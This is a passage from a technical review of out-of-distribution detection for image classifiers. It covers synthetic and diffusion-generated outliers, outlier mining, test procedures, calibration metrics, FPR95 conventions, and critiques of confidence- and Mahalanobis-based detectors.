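VOS helped a little on CIFAR-100 and not at all on ImageNet-100. NPOS did much better on CIFAR-100, but networks trained with it still wrongly classified 79.1% of scenes as familiar, compared with 11.1% of house numbers.

Newer methods try to place synthetic outliers more carefully. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) start halfway between two classes and take random steps that favour points far from the training features. They reject any point that is too similar to an inlier. They report an FPR95 improvement of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 but only 5.96% on CIFAR-100.

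*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) creates outliers by moving away from the centre of a class in directions in which its features hardly vary. It measures how unusual a point is by its squared distance from the centre divided by the variance in that direction. It places each outlier where it is more unusual than 95% of held-out inliers but less unusual than the most extreme 1%. If these limits are 6.25 and 9, the outliers in a direction with a variance of 0.04 lie between 0.5 and 0.6 units from the centre. In a direction with a variance of 4, they would have to lie between 5 and 6 units away.

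The aim is to avoid outliers that are too easy or impossible to separate from inliers. But by construction, about 4% of real inliers are as unusual as the virtual outliers, so the model's confidence on the rarest inliers needs checking. Karzanov and Detyniecki report that their method beats earlier ones on near outliers, such as unseen breeds of a familiar animal.

### Outliers from diffusion models

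Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They produce far more realistic images than the GANs of 2018. BOOD uses one as follows:

1. Train an image encoder whose features the diffusion model can turn into pictures.
2. For every training image, count how many small changes to its features it takes to change the predicted class.
3. Keep the images that need the fewest changes, and push their features two steps past the boundary.
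4. Generate a picture from each changed feature, and train the classifier on these pictures as outliers.

Liao and colleagues generated 100,000 images for CIFAR-100, which took about 7.5 of the method's nearly 17 hours. Their method beat DreamOOD by about 30 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 3.4 on ImageNet-100, so the CIFAR-100 result does not carry over to larger images.

Gao and colleagues guide the generator directly, starting from a description of a training class and adding a push at every step. One kind of push raises the image's energy under an ordinary classifier, and the other moves its features away from those of the training images. They generated 23,000 images for ImageNet-100 with many strengths of push, so that some outliers were close to the inliers and others were far away.

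In their experiments, ordinary training gave an FPR95 of 48.7% on ImageNet-100. Either kind of push alone lowered it to between 32% and 33%, and both together lowered it to 30.8%, while accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.2%. Their main result, 17.7%, also depends on a new detection score, which combines energy and feature distance using a weight calculated from the whole test set. A system that has to handle inputs one at a time can't calculate that weight, so 30.8% is the better guide to what the generated outliers contribute.

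Neither group's main comparison includes a classifier trained with real photographs as outliers. The results show that good generated outliers are much better than none, but they do not refute the earlier finding that real photographs work better than generated ones. Diffusion models are also limited by their training data. Liao and colleagues expect worse results on images that differ greatly from those the generator was trained on, presumably including medical scans.

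Generated outliers are most attractive when suitable real ones are hard to collect. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses them to train a system that must locate unfamiliar objects in traffic. Each outlier in the training images needs a box around it as well as a label, and a second model draws the boxes.

### Outlier mining

Outlier mining selects the most useful examples from an existing collection, usually by running the current classifier on it. *BOOD* measures how much selection can matter, although it selects images to alter rather than finished outliers. On CIFAR-100, pushing randomly chosen training images across the boundary gave an FPR95 of 44.3%. Choosing the images closest to the boundary instead lowered it to 10.7%.

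Selection rules can also be designed for a specific problem, such as datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. For each candidate outlier, *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) adds up the probabilities that the classifier gives to the rare classes. It then trains on three groups of outliers: those with high sums, which resemble rare classes; those with low sums, which resemble common classes; and those in between.

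Such a rule needs care because a rare class has few inliers to counterbalance the outliers that resemble it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $w$ is 0.80 for a common class whose inliers are twice as dense as the outliers. For a class a hundred times rarer with equally many similar outliers, $w$ is 0.04, and the best output is almost uniform even for real members of the class. Confidence on rare classes therefore has to be measured separately.

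Hard examples work best when added to a varied random sample. Keeping some random photographs in every batch is an easy way to avoid the gaps in coverage that hard examples alone would leave.

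## Testing the detector and comparing the methods

A detector trained on one collection of outliers has to recognise outliers from sources that were unavailable during training. A useful test therefore covers several kinds of unseen outlier, checks that the classifier still works on inliers, and repeats the training. Papers test in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### A test procedure

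1. Divide the inliers into training, validation and test sets. Choose the weight of the outlier term, the score and all other settings with the validation inliers and with outliers that appear in neither the training nor the test collections.
2. Set the threshold on the validation inliers, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of them. A threshold chosen to catch 95% of some outlier collection may catch far fewer of the outliers that turn up in use.
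3. Measure accuracy and calibration on the test inliers before and after training with outliers, and on altered inliers if the application has them.
4. Measure detection on near outliers, such as unseen classes of the same kind of photograph, and on far ones, such as digits or textures. Report every dataset separately.
5. Test on noise, scaled noise and adversarial noise. The search for adversarial noise should take more steps, from more starting points, than the search used in training.
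6. Train several times from different random weights and report the spread.

Separate figures are necessary in step 4 because an average can hide a failure. The Tiny ImageNet classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with Outlier Exposure had an average FPR95 of 14.0% over eight datasets. Its FPR95 was 45.4% and 49.0% on two kinds of random noise but averaged 2.9% on the other six datasets. Noise was among the easiest outliers for their CIFAR-10 classifier, so its difficulty can vary between networks. The choice of score also mattered, since replacing confidence with the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution raised the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%.

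For step 6, it matters whether a "run" repeats the training or only the prediction. Kristiadi and colleagues averaged their 2021 results over five prediction runs, and they reported a spread of 0.0 in an ordinary network's accuracy on all four datasets. A trained network without random weights gives the same answers every time, so this spread does not measure how much networks trained from different starting weights differ.

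The number of test outliers also limits how precisely we can measure a detector's performance. If a detector accepts about half of the outliers, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points with 100 outliers and 0.5 points with 10,000, so a one-point improvement on a small test set is weak evidence of a better detector.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues sort predictions by confidence into groups of about 100. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions and $g_b$ is the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, they compute

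$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,g_b^2}, \qquad \text{MAD error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|g_b|$$

The RMS error gives large gaps more weight than the MAD error does. If half the groups have no gap and the other half have a gap of 20 points, the MAD error is 10 points and the RMS error is about 14.

Both errors can be zero for a classifier whose confidence gives no clue to its mistakes. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident in each of 1,000 predictions and gets 990 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to find the ten mistakes. The soft F1 score detects this problem. Let $a_i$ be one minus the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The score is

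$$\frac{2\sum_i a_i m_i}{\sum_i a_i + \sum_i m_i}$$

In the example it is 0.01. If the classifier were 100% confident in its correct answers and 50% confident in its mistakes, it would be 0.67.

Outlier Exposure raised the soft F1 score from 0.40 to 0.70 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.52 to 0.88 for SVHN in a test where half the inputs were outliers and every answer on an outlier counted as a mistake. With so many outliers, the result depends heavily on detection, so calibration on inliers alone needs a separate check.

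Temperature scaling is a strong baseline for calibration on inliers. In the 2021 LULA experiments, it lowered expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 12.2% to 4.5%, while a Laplace approximation with LULA had an error of 7.5%. Temperature scaling also had lower error on SVHN (2.0% against 3.3%) and CIFAR-100 (4.1% against 5.3%), and the two tied on MNIST. As noted earlier, these errors are too high for the usual definition, but the comparison is still useful if they were all calculated the same way. Temperature scaling needs only labelled inliers, so it is the first method to try when calibration on inliers is the only problem.

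### Which class counts as positive

AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, but FPR95 is not. Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. If inliers are positive instead, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of inliers.

In the first section's example of five inliers and four outliers, FPR95 was 60% with outliers as the positive class. With inliers as the positive class, the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept all five inliers. That also accepts the two outliers with confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 50%.

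Hein and colleagues don't state whether they treat inliers or outliers as the positive class when computing FPR95, but one of their results indicates that they use inliers. Their SVHN classifier trained with CEDA had an average confidence of 94.6% on adversarial noise, an AUROC of 6.2% and an FPR95 of 94.0%. All three figures fit if about 94% of the noise images had a confidence near 100% and the other 6% were near the minimum of 10%. With inliers as positive, the detector would accept the confident 94%, which matches the reported FPR95. With outliers as positive, the detector would have to flag some of the noise images whose confidence was near 100% to catch 95% of the outliers. It would then also flag nearly every inlier, so FPR95 would be close to 100%.

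Kristiadi and colleagues do not state which class is positive either, but they also appear to count inliers as positive. Their CIFAR-100 classifier with temperature scaling had an average confidence of 76.8% on inliers and 56.5% on uniform noise, yet its FPR95 on this noise was 100.0%. This is plausible if inliers are positive, because every noise image could exceed the low threshold that 95% of inliers pass. If outliers were positive, the top 5% of noise images would need higher confidence than practically every inlier, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

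Counting inliers as positive matches how people can set a threshold in practice, because they have inliers from the application but not its future outliers. When a missed outlier is dangerous, it is more useful to count outliers as positive, which shows how many inliers the detector wrongly flags when it catches nearly all outliers.

### False alarms when outliers are rare

In its main experiments on CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure lowered FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers like those in the tests, and its threshold catches 95 of them:

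| | Ordinary network | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms among 9,900 inliers | about 3,455 | about 940 |
| Share of alarms that are outliers | 2.7% | 9.2% |

Outlier Exposure removes about 2,500 false alarms, but more than nine out of ten remaining alarms are still false. In the original tests, there was one outlier for every five inliers, and with that mixture two thirds of the same detector's alarms would be outliers. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers among the inputs and $f$ is the FPR95, the share of alarms that are outliers is

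$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When 1% of inputs are outliers, an FPR95 of about 1% means that about half of the alarms are real. The SVHN classifier trained with Outlier Exposure had an average FPR95 of only 0.07%. At that rate, among 10,000 inputs that include 100 outliers, it would catch 95 of the outliers and raise about seven false alarms.

Under the other convention, a detector with an FPR95 of 9.5% would accept 95% of inliers, so it would raise 495 false alarms and miss nine or ten of the 100 outliers, instead of raising 940 and missing five. Converting one figure into the other requires the confidences of individual inputs or the full ROC curve.

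### Differences between networks and test sets

Even with one convention, the network affects the result. Hendrycks and colleagues report the ordinary softmax baseline for four combinations of network and training code. None of these networks had trained on outliers:

| Network | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 28.4% | 57.5% |
| Wide ResNet, code from the GAN experiment | 32.3% | 66.6% |
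| Wide ResNet, main experiments | 34.9% | 62.7% |
| Wide ResNet, code for a network with a separate confidence output | 49.3% | 55.6% |

The baseline's score varies by 21 points across networks on CIFAR-10, and the network with the worst score there has the best score on CIFAR-100. The gain from training on outliers also varies. Outlier Exposure lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 25 points in the main experiments but by only 14 points for the all-convolutional network, which started with a better baseline score.

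Part of the variation can come from accuracy. AUROC averages over all inliers, so it splits into a part for inliers that the classifier labels correctly and a part for those it gets wrong. If $a$ is the accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Misclassified inliers often have low confidence, which makes them hard to tell from outliers. Suppose the AUROC against outliers is 95% for correctly classified inliers and 50% for misclassified ones. A classifier with 95% accuracy then has an overall AUROC of 92.8%, and one with 75% accuracy has 83.8%, a difference due entirely to classification accuracy. This matters when comparing the papers because the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with about 5% in the other two papers.

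The averages also cover different outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues average over eight datasets for CIFAR-10, three of them artificial, while Kristiadi and colleagues use six, two of them noise. Hein and colleagues removed classes similar to CIFAR-10 from their ImageNet test set and used only the classroom images from LSUN. It is safest to compare methods that share a network, training outliers and test sets. Across papers, one can at most compare how much each method improved on its own baseline for the same pair of datasets.

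### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

All of these papers use one difficult pair, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. The two datasets have no classes in common, but their photographs are similar. For example, CIFAR-10 includes trucks and CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks. A classifier could reasonably be confident that a pickup is a truck, but the test counts the image as an outlier.

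| Method | Training outliers | AUROC without it | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | Web photographs | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CEDA | Noise | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| ACET | Worst cases near noise | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| LULA, October 2020 | Noise | 84.8% | 84.2% |

Only Outlier Exposure, which trained on photographs, helped. It lowered the share of inliers wrongly flagged as outliers from 43.5% to 28.0%. ACET barely changed the share of outliers accepted, which went from 71.5% to 71.1%.

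ACET made the network completely uncertain on noise, but average confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 76.4%. As with the classroom photographs discussed earlier, this is because noise practically never looks like a photograph of a pickup truck, so the noise term doesn't directly train the network's output on such a photograph. The network can achieve a low loss by recognising the smooth, shapeless patches in the noise and leaving its response to objects unchanged.

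ACET's search does not close this gap, because it starts from noise and, as Hein and colleagues note, ends at images with no inlier-like structure. LULA has the same problem, because a unit trained to respond to noise but not to CIFAR-10 photographs may well stay near zero on other photographs too.

Training on photographs does not guarantee success either. In 2021, Kristiadi and colleagues compared several methods on one architecture, with downscaled ImageNet photographs as the training outliers. The last column gives the share of CIFAR-100 images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers:

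| Method | Confidence on CIFAR-10 | Confidence on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.2% | 78.7% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary network, temperature scaling | 94.8% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.1% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 95.7% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Plain Laplace | 96.9% | 77.3% | 59.7% |
| Plain Laplace with LULA | 96.2% | 73.4% | 58.7% |
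| Tuned prior variance | 90.6% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| Tuned prior variance with LULA | 83.4% | 46.6% | 50.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 97.3% | 78.1% | 58.0% |
| Outlier Exposure with LULA | 97.0% | 76.6% | 57.5% |

LULA improved each of its three starting points by about one point or less. Temperature scaling, which uses no outliers, improved the ordinary network by 4.2 points, which put it ahead of Outlier Exposure. The lowest figure, 50.4%, comes with a large loss of confidence on inliers. An ensemble with temperature scaling, which requires training five networks, came within 1.3 points of that figure while staying 95.7% confident on inliers, close to its accuracy of 95.5%.

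Outlier Exposure did not lower average confidence on CIFAR-100 in this comparison, although it worked well on outliers less like CIFAR-10. Compared with plain Laplace, it reduced the share of house numbers accepted from 38.9% to 22.8% and the share of uniform noise accepted from 73.9% to zero. An average over all the test sets would hide the poor result on CIFAR-100. That result may be weaker than in the 2019 experiments because this comparison used ImageNet photographs instead of 80 Million Tiny Images, but the networks and training procedures also differed.

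Results are worse still for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%, and ACET raised it from 71.8% to 72.0%. In the 2021 comparison, the ordinary network accepted 83.0% of CIFAR-10 images, LULA and Outlier Exposure each accepted over 81%, and the ensemble accepted 77.2%. The ordinary network misclassified a quarter of the CIFAR-100 test images, which probably explains part of the difficulty, because it also has low confidence on many of these inliers.

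### Uncertainty about the label

Better outliers may not be enough if confidence is the wrong quantity to measure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on confidence conflate two kinds of uncertainty. Label uncertainty is uncertainty about which of the known classes an input belongs to. OOD uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution at all. A detector that uses the first as a substitute for the second fails in two situations:

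- An inlier can have an ambiguous label, in which case low confidence is correct but the detector flags a familiar input.
- An outlier can share the features that separate the known classes, in which case the network is confident and the detector accepts it.

The second failure occurs because a classifier needs to learn only features that distinguish its training classes. For example, a network trained to tell cars from trucks never has to learn how dogs differ from trucks. If a dog has the features that the network associates with trucks, the network may confidently classify it as a truck.

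Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as softmax confidence tend to give state-of-the-art results, even on newer, harder benchmarks. Pearce and colleagues attributed such success to the tendency of unfamiliar images to lack the features of any training class. That tendency can produce a high average AUROC even when the scores fail on particular outliers.

Whether the first failure matters depends on what the detector is for. A system that hands difficult cases to a person should probably hand over ambiguous inliers too, but a hospital watching for a new disease would count them as false alarms. Counting the flagged inliers that the classifier gets wrong shows how many false alarms would be useful to hand over. In the earlier example with 940 false alarms, a classifier error rate of 5.3% means about 520 mistakes among the 9,900 inliers. Even if the detector flagged all of these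 mistakes, about 420 false alarms would be inliers that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Distances between features

Replacing confidence with a distance between internal features does not avoid the problem. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If $e(x)$ is the vector of last-layer features, $\mu_c$ is its mean for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, the outlier score is

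$$\min_c\,(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x) - \mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class, with each direction measured in units of its own spread. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the outliers. The score's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so their features overlapped.

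To estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap, they took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of inliers from those of a given outlier dataset. Unlike an ordinary detector, the oracle has labelled examples of the outliers it must detect, but it still could not clearly separate them from inliers on the challenging datasets. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

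Irrelevant features are a second source of error. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and the outliers differ from one class of inliers by 4 standard deviations in a single feature. The squared distance of an inlier from the class mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. For an outlier it averages 116, so the two overlap heavily and the AUROC is only about 77%. Measuring the distance in only the relevant feature would raise the AUROC to 99.5%.

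The difficulty is knowing which features are relevant. Li and colleagues kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation in the combined features of inliers and outliers, choosing the number that gave the best result. This improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one outlier dataset did worse on others. For example, with a small vision transformer, the directions that helped detect unseen ImageNet classes made it harder to detect textures and wildlife photographs. A user who doesn't know which outliers will appear therefore can't choose the right directions.

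### Whether training on outliers answers the objection

The argument is strongest against classifiers trained only on inliers. Training on outliers pushes a network to learn features that it would not need for the known classes alone. If the training outliers included dogs and many other animals, the network in the example would have to distinguish cats from other animals to lower its loss. The oracle's error is irreducible only for fixed features, and training the whole network on outliers can change those features. The oracle is also linear, so a more flexible detector might detect some outliers that the oracle could not.

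Li and colleagues nevertheless say that Outlier Exposure, an extra class for outliers, Bayesian methods and ensembles do not resolve the mismatch. Their objection to Outlier Exposure is fair when the score is confidence, which cannot separate the one-euro coins from the poker chips in the earlier example. An extra class or an energy score can separate them, but it measures only whether an input looks more like the inliers or the training outliers. An outlier unlike both can still pass as familiar, so the test outliers have to come from new sources.

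The objection applies differently to LULA and ensembles. Disagreement between plausible networks can help tell outliers from ambiguous inliers, as it did with the false-label ensembles. But if every network has learned the same features for telling cars from trucks, they may all confidently classify the dog as a truck. Raising output variance on training outliers helps with the dog only if the network's features already distinguish it from the inliers, or if training changes the features so that they do. LULA leaves the original features fixed, and the last-layer units in its 2021 version could use only what the trained network had already extracted from the image.

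### Newer benchmarks and larger models

The tests have become harder since the first of these methods appeared. Li and colleagues describe newer benchmarks that have larger images and more classes, and that distinguish unseen classes from altered photographs of known ones. Their own experiments use unseen ImageNet classes, textures and wildlife photographs. Results on small images poorly predict results on such tests. In Wan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, for example, Outlier Exposure missed far more near outliers on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-10.

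Li and colleagues list larger models and datasets among the remedies that do not fix the mismatch. They found overlapping features in two residual networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For the vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for almost all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. So these networks had learned more useful features than the distance could use without examples of the outliers.

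That result suggests that outliers can help even a large model learn which of its existing features matter. The benefit may be smaller when pretraining has already covered the relevant objects, as it may have for CLIP on CIFAR-10. A fair test of such a model would use classes too new or obscure to have appeared in its pretraining data, and compare its scores on them with and without outlier training.
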